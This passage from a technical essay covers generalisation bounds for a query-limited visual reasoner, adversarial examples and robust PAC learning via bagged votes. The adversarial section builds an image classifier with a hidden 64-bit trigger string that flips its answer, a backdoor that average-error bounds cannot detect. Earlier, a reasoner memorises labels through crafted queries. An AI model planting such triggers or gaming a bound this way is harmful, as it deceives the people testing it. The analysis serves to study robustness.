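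Ye and colleagues gave three language models two attempts at each candidate question without the picture, and discarded the question if any model was right both times. This removes questions whose wording gives the answer away, but a reasoner could still memorise the answers to the remaining 641.

Ye and colleagues' lemma fails because it conditions on the actual training questions and labels, so anything the model memorises about them counts as zero information. Steinke and Zakynthinou instead condition on a doubled sample, from which coin tosses select the training examples. A lookup table reveals every toss, so their bound is 1.18, which is harmless because the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1. Recent work such as *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) still uses a doubled sample or a similar construction.

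The final theorem holds for any interface with at least two possible replies, because $\sqrt{2C}$ is then above 1 and no gap can be that large. With only one possible reply, the theorem implies a gap of zero, and the lookup table is a counterexample.

The obvious repair is to drop the conditioning and count all the information the model holds about its training examples:

$$I(W;Z^n,Q^n,Y^n) = I(W;Q^n,Y^n) + I(W;Z^n\mid Q^n,Y^n).$$

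The interface limits only the second term, and the first can be as large as the questions and labels allow. A more serious problem with the repair is that the reasoner writes its own queries. In the proof, the photograph and the question determine the transcript once the sensor is fixed. In VISTA, the transcript also depends on $W$, because reasoners with different weights send different queries and get different replies.

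For example, suppose the same yes/no question is asked about every photograph, so that a lookup table of questions is useless, and half the correct answers are yes. The reasoner learns to send one long query that describes each training photograph labelled "yes": does the picture show a dog on a green sofa, or three cups beside a laptop, or any of some 300 other scenes? It gives the reply as its answer. It gets every training photograph right, but if no new photograph matches the list, it answers no to all the new ones and is wrong half the time.

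The interface let through only one bit per photograph. On the training examples that bit equals the label, so the lemma's conditional information is again zero. The repaired version also fails. An unordered list of scenes reveals nothing about the transcripts and labels except how many labels were "yes", and that count carries at most 6.5 nats for 641 examples. Xu and Raginsky's bound would then give a gap of 7 points, but the true gap is 50 points. Their theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a loss that depends on the model and a fixed example, and this model rewrites the example.

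VISTA's sensor should refuse a query like that, since its instructions rule out combining several inferences. But the refusals depend on a written prompt, and the theorem doesn't limit queries. A reasoner could also plausibly learn details of photographs it never receives. Training ran for 60 steps, each with 64 questions and eight dialogues per question. The proof counts one transcript per question, but training produced 30,720 dialogues, or about 48 for every training question, and the reasoner could ask something different in each.

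Others had encountered the same difficulty. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe a feature extractor that outputs the correct label for every training input. Its output has an entropy of one bit on balanced training data, but it can output anything on other inputs. They conclude that limiting the entropy of learned features cannot by itself guarantee generalisation. According to *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023), a 2019 conjecture about compressed representations in neural networks had also treated a learned encoder, which compresses the input, as though it were fixed in advance.

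The theorem is a short addition to Ye and colleagues' applied paper, and they label it informal in the main text. Their experiments measure accuracy on separate benchmarks, and those results do not depend on the theorem.

### Counting predictors instead

A sound bound is available if the interface is fixed. Every example must have the same yes/no question, and the queries must be chosen before seeing the training data. Later queries may depend on earlier replies if the rule for choosing them was also fixed beforehand. The sensor must be deterministic, as VISTA's is meant to be at temperature 0. Each photograph then produces one of $M$ possible transcripts.

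Under these conditions the size of the reasoner stops mattering. It may have seven billion parameters, but all it can do is assign yes or no to each transcript, and there are only $2^M$ ways to do that. Goel (2025), in *Application*, a set of lecture notes, writes out the fixed-list argument for such finite classes. For one predictor chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the empirical risk strays from the population risk by more than $\varepsilon$:

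$$\Pr\bigl[\,|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\,\bigr] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that any of the $2^M$ predictors strays that far is at most the sum of their separate chances, $2^M\cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor satisfies

$$|L_D(h)-L_S(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{M\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

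Since the bound holds for all of them at once, it holds for whichever one training selects. It also covers a reasoner that randomises its answers, because a random mixture's gap is an average of its members' gaps. Unlike $\sqrt{2C}$, the bound shrinks as $n$ grows, and it applies to a single training run rather than an average over runs.

Three rounds of yes, no or refusal allow $3^3 = 27$ transcripts. With 641 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is

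$$\sqrt{\frac{27\ln 2+\ln 40}{1282}} = 0.13.$$

The table compares the two bounds for other numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Possible transcripts | $\sqrt{2C}$ | Counting bound, $n=641$, $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.48 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.57 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 243 | 3.31 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 729 | 3.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 4.19 | 1.88 (vacuous) |
| 24 | 282 billion | 7.26 | about 12,000 (vacuous) |

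Each extra round triples the number of possible transcripts, so the counting bound loosens quickly. It becomes vacuous at seven rounds, which is about the average number that VISTA's trained reasoner used on one benchmark. At 24 rounds, bounding the gap at 10 points would take about ten trillion examples.

None of these figures is a guarantee for VISTA, whose 641 questions differ from one another and whose reasoner learns what to ask. The argument partly extends to this setting. With four answer options instead of two, $\ln 2$ becomes $\ln 4$ and the bound for three rounds rises from 13 to 18 points. The count can also include the reasoner's choice of queries. Three rounds with three possible replies have 13 points at which the reasoner must choose a query: one at the start, three after the first reply and nine after the second. If it picks from a menu of 100 queries fixed in advance, there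 are $100^{13}$ ways to choose, which adds 60 nats to the numerator and raises the two-option bound to 25 points. Free-form queries of twenty tokens would add about 2,800 nats, which would make the bound vacuous with this amount of data.

### Could the price per bit be lower?

Because $M$ is exponential in the number of bits, each additional bit of transcript doubles the main term. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound that looks much cheaper. For an encoder fixed independently of the training data, the gap is roughly at most

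$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+1}{n}},$$

up to factors that stay nearly constant as $n$ grows. The information here is what the representation $Z$ retains about one input $X$ beyond its label $Y$, and it is not multiplied by $n$. This is the kind of result that a bit budget would need.

However, the hidden factors matter at realistic sample sizes. Suppose that all 282 billion transcripts of a 24-round interface are equally likely and that coin tosses decide the labels. A learner that memorises 641 transcripts will have no training errors and a 50% error on new data, a gap of 0.5. The retained information is 26.4 nats, so the visible part of the formula gives about 0.2, and the hidden factors must account for the rest of the gap. For a learner free to memorise any table, the gap stays near one half until the sample is large enough for transcripts to repeat. Such a learner does need exponentially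 many samples, and a guarantee that requires fewer must make some assumption about which tables the learner will choose.

When the encoder learns from the same data, Kawaguchi and colleagues add a second term for the information the encoder stores about its training sample. The menu of queries plays the same role in the counting bound. Their experiments also give a reason not to rely on input compression alone. In networks trained on a toy clustering problem, the estimated information the features kept about the input had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the generalisation gap. When training explicitly penalised that information, the correlation fell to -0.04, and adding an estimate of the information in the weights raised it to at most 0.08.

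A budget also has to be a hard cap rather than an average. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed representation with entropy $H$ bits, a number of examples exponential in $H/\varepsilon$ is enough for a gap of $\varepsilon$, and that some distributions need nearly that many. In their example, adapted to an interface, 99% of photographs produce the same transcript and the other 1% are spread evenly over more than $2^{90}$ transcripts, so the average information is only one bit. If the labels of the rare transcripts follow no pattern, no realistic sample could bring the error below half a percent.

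The counting bound is also an average-case guarantee, because the classifier can assign either label to a transcript that never occurs under $D$ without changing the empirical or population risk. If a new camera or an adversary makes such a transcript common, the 13-point bound no longer applies.

Work on training models from human judgements uses similar limits. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats the person giving feedback as a channel of limited capacity and derives a complexity term that grows as the number of examples times that capacity. To turn this result into an upper bound on true risk, Cao likewise has to assume that the training data and the cases on which risk is measured come from the same distribution.

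## Why a small average error leaves room for adversarial inputs

A classifier can pass any realistic test and still fail every time an informed attacker wants it to. We can build one from the cat-and-dog classifier $c$, which has a 1% error. We first choose 64 of the numbers that record a photograph's pixels. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and whether it is odd or even gives one bit, so every photograph contains a 64-bit string. Before training begins, we fix one such string, $k$. The new classifier $h$ gives the same answer as $c$ unless a photograph contains $k$, in which case it gives the opposite answer.

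Camera noise makes the last bit of a pixel value close to random. If all strings are equally likely, a photograph from the source carries $k$ with probability $2^{-64}$, so the error of $h$ exceeds that of $c$ by at most this amount. At a billion photographs a second, finding one that carries $k$ would take 585 years on average. But an attacker who knows $k$ can write it into any photograph by changing about 32 pixel values by one step each, which nobody would notice. So if $c$ ignores these last bits, the robust risk of $h$ is 100%, as it was for the corner-pixel classifier.

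The string existed before training, so it contains no information about the sample, and $h$ absorbs as many bits as $c$. The two also have the same empirical risk unless the sample contains the string. Any bound on average error or absorbed bits that holds for $c$ therefore holds for $h$ to within $2^{-64}$, and it cannot exclude $h$ unless it can resolve differences smaller than that. Testing could show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below $2^{-64}$ only after about 55 billion billion photographs without a mistake.

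The corner-pixel classifier failed only on photographs that the source never produces. Here the source could produce every altered photograph, though only rarely, so restricting attackers to realistic inputs would not prevent the failures.

### Rare errors that nobody planted

Ordinary training can produce errors that are almost as rare. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

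A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. After rotating the input, it computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ and classifies the point as "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors only if all 500 learned coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, 325 coefficients fell outside this range, yet they estimated an error rate of about $10^{-20}$, lower than the hidden string's $5\times10^{-20}$. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its squared length fairly evenly over the coordinates, so high coefficients offset low ones and the sum is close to the average coefficient. An attacker can push the sum above 1 by moving the point towards coordinates whose coefficients are above 1.

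Training for a low average loss can introduce such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from coefficients that were all correct, further training lowered the average loss, but adversarial inputs appeared within 1,000 steps. With 50 million training points instead of one million, the network reached a flawless solution.

### Gaussian isoperimetry

Common errors are within an attacker's reach too, for a geometric reason. Let an input consist of $n$ independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of that bell curve below $t$. If the classifier's error set $E$ has probability $\varepsilon$, then the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, gives

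$$\Pr[\text{distance from } x \text{ to } E \le r] \;\ge\; \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)+r\bigr).$$

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the classifier errs exactly when the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. Half of all inputs have a positive first number, so they lie within 2.33 of an error. For 99% of inputs the first number is above $-2.33$, so they lie within 4.65 of an error. These distances do not depend on $n$, but the length of a typical input grows as $\sqrt{n}$, because the other numbers add to its length without moving it away from the error set. In 3,072 dimensions, as for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a typical input has length 55, and a shift of 2.33 is only 4% of that.

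The inequality also implies that this flat boundary is the best possible arrangement. For any other error set with the same probability, at least as many inputs lie within a given distance of an error, so concentrating the errors in a remote region cannot make the classifier more robust. Making errors rarer increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$.

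| Error rate | Half of inputs lie within | 99% of inputs lie within | First distance as a share of typical length (3,072 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.05 | 7% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 9% |
| $2^{-64}$ | 9.1 | 11.4 | 16% |

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small, a general phenomenon mathematicians call concentration of measure.

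In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the inequality to real image classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to test images, since photographs themselves do not follow a Gaussian distribution. They measured how often each of five networks misclassified the noisy images and searched for the error nearest to each noisy image. The typical distance was close to the maximum that the inequality allows, so these nearby errors are unsurprising given how often the networks fail in random noise.

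The inequality proves nothing about the original, noise-free images, but a network with a flat decision boundary would behave similarly. If such a network errs on 1% of noisy versions of an image, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel value, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, while the noise typically moves the image by 5.5. Ford and colleagues found that this prediction was roughly right for most test images. One exception was a digit classifier trained to resist small perturbations. It did resist them, but it got only 78% right in noise where an ordinary network got 97%.

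### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several groups have used such geometry to prove that adversarial inputs must exist, each under a different assumption about the data. Gilmer and colleagues assume the data points are distributed uniformly on a sphere in $n$ dimensions. If a classifier errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these points, the average distance to an error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.10 for 1% error in 500 dimensions. Three very different networks, one with 29 million parameters, came close to this limit.

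Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume only concentration. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than $b$ from a set containing at least half of all inputs. They prove that if the error rate exceeds $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. Otherwise, at least half of the inputs would form a set $A$ with no error within $b$. Every error would then lie farther than $b$ from $A$, but at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of inputs can lie that far away, which is less than the error rate. Applying concentration a second time extends the result from half of the inputs to almost all.

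Their theorem covers inputs made of many independent components, where distance is the number of components changed. With 3,072 components and 1% error, a standard inequality that they quote implies that changing 128 components is enough to cause an error on half of all inputs, and changing 169 is enough for 99%. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match, so they are far from independent.

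Both theorems start from a classifier that makes some errors. Other theorems apply even to a perfect classifier because they define a successful attack differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes attacks that must cause a real error from attacks that only have to change the prediction. Under the second definition, an attack may succeed by turning a cat into something that really is a dog. This possibility matters little if the true classes are far apart, but a great deal if they touch.

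Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, take the second approach for images whose $n$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images, and let $U$ be the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere. A random image from the class is misclassified, or lies within distance $r$ of an image with another label, with probability at least

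$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

If the class were spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ would be 1 and a distance of 1 would be enough for 99.97% of them. But if each of 3,072 pixel values stayed within half of its range, $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing below a distance of about 18, a third of the largest distance possible. Shafahi and colleagues recognise this limitation and call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. They also argue that high dimension alone does not cause the vulnerability. Enlarging a digit image by repeating its pixels adds dimensions, but the smallest perturbation that must fool every classifier grows in proportion to the image's length.

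Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function turns $d$ independent Gaussian numbers into an image, as many image generators do. If moving those numbers by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most $L$, and no class covers more than half of the images, then for more than 80% of images some shift of at most $2L$ changes the label. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so for $L=1$ and $d=100$ a shift of $2L$ is about a fifth of the image's length. The theorem holds for every classifier, including people, so Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many inputs.

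### Why natural images may escape

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) also start from human vision in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, and ask what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. An image labelled "cat" is safe only if it is farther from the edge of the region labelled "cat" than the attacker can move it. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about four parts in a hundred trillion of its volume. A robust classifier therefore generally requires at least one class to put most of its probability into a tiny volume.

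Pal and colleagues call such data concentrated. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, in which probability spreads so widely that every sizeable set is close to almost every point. They also prove a converse, that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own small region and the regions are well separated. In one example, they pack a class tightly around a point on a sphere. The density of that class has no upper limit, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes vacuous. A flat boundary then separates the classes robustly.

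Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks on this dataset usually change each value by at most 0.031. If whole classes are at least $2r$ apart, a rule that assigns every input to the nearest class withstands any change smaller than $r$, because the altered image is still closest to its own class.

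The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because samples in high dimensions are far apart anyway. If Gilmer and colleagues' inner sphere were cut in half to make two classes, the classes would touch along the cut, and about 98% of all points would lie within roughly 0.1 of it. Yet the classes would seem widely separated in the sample, because no two of the 10,000 sampled points were closer than 1.25. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result about whole classes carries over to real images only if the samples are representative.

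In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the role of concentration of measure more directly by searching real datasets for error sets that stay small even when an attacker can move each image slightly. On CIFAR-10, they found a set containing 14% of test images, and only 29% of test images were within 8/255 of it. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks had an ordinary error of 13%, but attacks of that size raised it to 53%. Concentration therefore cannot account for the whole failure. For handwritten digits, the figures corresponding to 29% and 53% were much closer, at 8% and 11%.

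The 29% refers to a set of images, and nobody has trained a classifier that errs only on that set. Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves for some problems. The geometric theorems do not show that robust image classifiers are impossible, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration on the sphere probably does not by itself explain practical adversarial examples.

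### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on the content of the data. A feature here is any number computed from the input, and it is useful if it correlates with the correct label. Some useful features are robust, but an attacker can make others irrelevant or misleading with a small change to the input, as Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) summarise the idea in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on both kinds because both improve accuracy.

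A model problem by Tsipras and colleagues, described by Yang and colleagues, shows why minimising average error can favour features that an attacker can easily change. One feature matches the label, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 3,071, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 for one class and $-0.05$ for the other. A single weak feature is right only 52% of the time, but the average of all of them is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, can make one class look like the other and reduce the average's accuracy to 0.3%. The first feature would survive that shift, but a learner that minimises average error has reason to prefer the weak ones because together they are more accurate when there is no attack.

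The main evidence for the account is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes. They altered training images slightly so that a network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images still generalised to ordinary ones. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that do predict the label.

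More recent work partly supports the account. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to medical images, and *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on training methods for robustness, treats reliance on fragile features as the main cause of vulnerability. But *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and argues that fragile features can mislead a network even without an attacker. It also cites 2023 research reporting that these features are useful only when networks train on labelled data.

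Other researchers doubt that features explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial inputs exploit "bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights that don't correspond to any feature of the data. The hidden string is an extreme case, since it predicts nothing about cats or dogs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a third cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

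An attack that works on two networks may not exploit a feature of the data, even though a blind spot in one network should not carry over to another. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, if images come from a smooth generator with many inputs and two classifiers are both accurate enough, most images have at least one small perturbation that changes the answers of both. Geometry alone could therefore make attacks that transfer possible, even without fragile features.

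## How many examples a robust classifier needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner has to find it from a limited sample. Robust PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a model for studying how many examples this takes. The learner receives $n$ independent examples from $D$ and knows the perturbation set $U(x)$ of every input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must produce a classifier whose robust risk is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest robust risk in a given class of VC dimension $d$. The problem is realisable if some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, and agnostic if we don't assume that one does.

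For years the best known sample size could be exponential in $d$. In August 2026 Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that a sample size linear in $d$ is enough in the realisable case. A month later Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently, proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in either case, up to constant factors. Both results depend on combining many classifiers by vote.

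### Information bounds already cover the robust loss

For a learner that stores little information about its training sample, the existing bound of Xu and Raginsky is enough. It holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including the robust loss, so the expected robust risk exceeds the expected robust error on the training sample by at most $\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2n)}$. This margin is the same as for the ordinary loss, because $I(S;W)$ does not depend on the loss. For the language model that Morris and colleagues tuned with 13 numbers, the margin is still 9.8 percentage points, even if an adversary may replace each maths problem with the worst of a fixed set of rewordings. A guarantee would then require only measuring the model's accuracy on the worst rewording of each training problem.

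Robust training error is hard to measure because an attack can prove that an error exists, but its failure to find one proves very little. The hidden-string classifier has a robust risk of 100% on both its training sample and new photographs, so the gap between them is zero and the theorem holds. A tester who does not know the string would probably miss it and report a robust training error of about 1%.

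The tester can still make a narrower claim about one particular attack, because whether it succeeds is also a loss between 0 and 1. If that attack rarely succeeds on the training sample and the model stores little information, it will on average rarely succeed on new examples from $D$, although a better attack could still succeed every time.

Other standard tools carry over similarly. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) applies a mutual-information bound to clean and adversarial errors together, but describes mutual information as almost impossible to estimate during training. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) uses differential privacy to derive a high-probability bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the generalisation gap of adversarial training. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024)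 relies on stability, which measures how little the trained model changes when one training example does. Its bounds grow with the size of the allowed perturbation and also cover ordinary training, where that size is zero.

### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

Finite VC dimension guarantees less in robust learning than in ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, picking the member of the class with the fewest training errors works for every class of finite VC dimension. The robust counterpart, robust empirical risk minimisation, picks the member with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered examples, approximates this rule. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that robust empirical risk minimisation can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1, as can every other proper learner, meaning one that must output a member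 of the class.

Their construction can be illustrated with 3,000 photographs of cats whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class labels every image "cat" except for 1,000 flaws, which are altered images it labels "dog". Each of a classifier's flaws lies in the perturbation set of a different photograph. The class contains one classifier for every choice of 1,000 photographs, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

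This class has VC dimension at most 1. To label two images in every possible way, it would need one classifier that labels both "dog" and another that labels only one "dog". Those two classifiers would share a flaw, and no two classifiers in the class do. The patterns of robust errors are much more varied, because a classifier has a robust error on exactly the photographs it has flaws near, and these can be any 1,000 of the 3,000. If the class also allowed other numbers of flaws, it could produce every pattern of robust errors on all 3,000 photographs. The robust loss would then have VC dimension at least 3,000, although the class itself would still have VC dimension 1.

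Now suppose the source produces only 2,000 of the photographs, all equally often. The classifier whose flaws all lie near the other 1,000 has a robust risk of zero. A learner given 1,000 examples cannot determine which of the remaining photographs the source can produce. If it is proper, it must choose a classifier with 1,000 flaws, and its safest choice is one whose flaws lie near unseen photographs. The source can produce at least half of the unseen photographs, so on average at least 500 of its 2,000 photographs have a flaw nearby, a robust risk of at least 25%. A larger sample would solve this problem, but Montasser and colleagues combine such classes, one for each sample size, into a single class of VC dimension 1. For that class, every proper learner fails on some distribution, however large the finite sample.

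An improper learner may output a classifier from outside the class, such as "always cat", which is perfectly robust here. Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. Theirs runs the robust minimiser on many small subsets of the sample and combines the results by boosting, which repeatedly shifts weight to the cases that earlier classifiers got wrong. The final vote is right on every perturbation of every training example, and anyone can rebuild it from some $k$ of the $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its robust risk is then at most

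$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

The bound requires a large sample because $k$ is of order $d\,d^*$. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. For $d=10$ that maximum is 2,047, which makes $k$ about 20,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is then vacuous until the sample reaches about 280,000 examples.

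### A vote over random subsets

The 2026 papers replace boosting with bagging, an older method that trains the same learner on many random subsamples and takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. The table compares the sample sizes, ignoring constant factors.

| Result | Examples, realisable | Examples, agnostic | Calls to the robust minimiser, realisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$, times logarithms | $d\,d^*/\varepsilon^2$, times logarithms | about $n^d$ |
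| Montasser, August 2026 | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, times logarithms | about $d^*$ |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026 | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ | about $n\,d^*$ |

The rates in the last row are the best possible, because robust learning is ordinary learning when $U(x)$ contains only $x$, and no ordinary learning method can learn every class with fewer examples. AI systems contributed to both proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and Montasser also used ChatGPT to help develop several ideas and proofs.

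Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, runs the robust minimiser on every subset of the sample and takes a vote of the $2^n$ resulting classifiers on each input. This is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide whether to keep each example, then averaging over all outcomes of the tosses.

The flawed classifiers illustrate why this helps. Suppose the vote is trained on all but one photograph in the sample and gets some altered version of the left-out photograph wrong. Only one classifier has a flaw at that altered image, so it must hold more than half of the votes. Half of all subsets of the full sample omit the photograph, so this classifier comes from more than a quarter of all subsets. But the minimiser never returns a classifier with a flaw near a photograph in its own subset, because a flawless one is available. A classifier with flaws near $k$ of the sampled photographs can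 therefore come only from subsets that omit all $k$, which are a share $2^{-k}$ of the total. This share must exceed a quarter, so $k$ must be 1. At most three classifiers can each come from more than a quarter of the subsets, so the vote fails on at most three left-out photographs, however large the sample is.

Testing on a left-out photograph is equivalent to testing on a new one, so after 1,000 examples the vote's expected robust risk is at most 3 in 1,001, or about 0.3%, compared with 25% or more for every proper learner.

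### The counting proof

For a general class in the realisable case, call a training example hard if the vote trained on the other examples misclassifies at least one of its perturbations. Let $q$ be the number of hard examples. For each hard example $i$, fix one such perturbation $z_i$ as a witness. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that $q\le 60d$ by counting subsets in two ways.

Half of all subsets omit example $i$, and at least half of the classifiers from those subsets are wrong at $z_i$. So at least a quarter of all subsets yield a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. Classifiers are therefore wrong at an average of at least $q/4$ of the $q$ witnesses, taken over all subsets. Since no classifier is wrong at more than $q$ witnesses, at least $1/16$ of the subsets yield a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ or more.

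Now record each classifier's pattern of right and wrong answers at the witnesses. The witnesses are $q$ fixed points, and a standard result called Sauer's lemma limits a class of VC dimension $d$ to at most $(eq/d)^d$ patterns on them when $q$ is at least $d$. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least

$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

subsets. But the minimiser makes no robust errors on the examples in its subset, so a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$ must come from a subset that omits example $i$. Every subset behind the pattern omits the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do that. Together these facts give

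$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once $q$ reaches $60d$.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also sketch a version based on mutual information. A fair coin toss decides whether the subset includes each example. If the classifier is always right at the witness $z_i$ when the subset includes the corresponding example, and wrong at least half the time when it does not, then whether it errs at $z_i$ gives at least 0.31 bits of information about that toss. The tosses are independent, so the whole pattern of errors gives at least $0.31q$ bits. By Sauer's lemma, the pattern can hold at most $d\log_2(eq/d)$ bits. Therefore $q$ is at most about $18d$, a better constant than the counting argument's.

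The expected robust risk of a vote trained on $n$ examples is thus at most about $18d/n$. For a class of VC dimension 10, about 18,000 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of 1%. The bound does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets, which may be infinite, because the proof uses only one witness per example.

An expected value does not guarantee much about a single run. To get a high-probability bound, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first $t$ examples for each $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, and then take the majority of these votes. For the agnostic case, they keep the share of "yes" votes as a score and choose the cut-off on held-out examples instead of fixing it at one half. If the best member of the class has robust risk $R^*$, the learner's robust risk exceeds it by at most a constant times

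$$\sqrt{R^*B}+B,\qquad B=\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This means learning a nearly robust class takes almost as few examples as learning a perfectly robust one. With $B=0.0001$ and $R^*=1\%$, the expression is 0.11 percentage points, whereas the simpler bound $\sqrt{B}$ is 1 percentage point.

### Why a vote succeeds where one classifier fails

The adversary's advantage over a single classifier is that it can choose the perturbation after seeing that classifier. Against a vote, it needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the voters at once. Montasser expresses the difference as a change in the order of two operations. Let $f_S$ be the robust minimiser's output on a random sample $S$ of $n$ examples, and compare

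$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_S\bigl[f_S(z)\ne y\bigr]\Bigr]
\quad\text{with}\quad
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_S(z)\ne y\bigr]\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side takes the worst perturbation inside the average over samples, so each classifier faces the perturbation that is worst for it. This is the expected robust risk of a single minimiser, and it can stay above a positive constant however large $n$ is. The left-hand side averages over samples first, so the adversary must use one perturbation against all the minimisers. In the realisable case, this side shrinks roughly as $d/n$.

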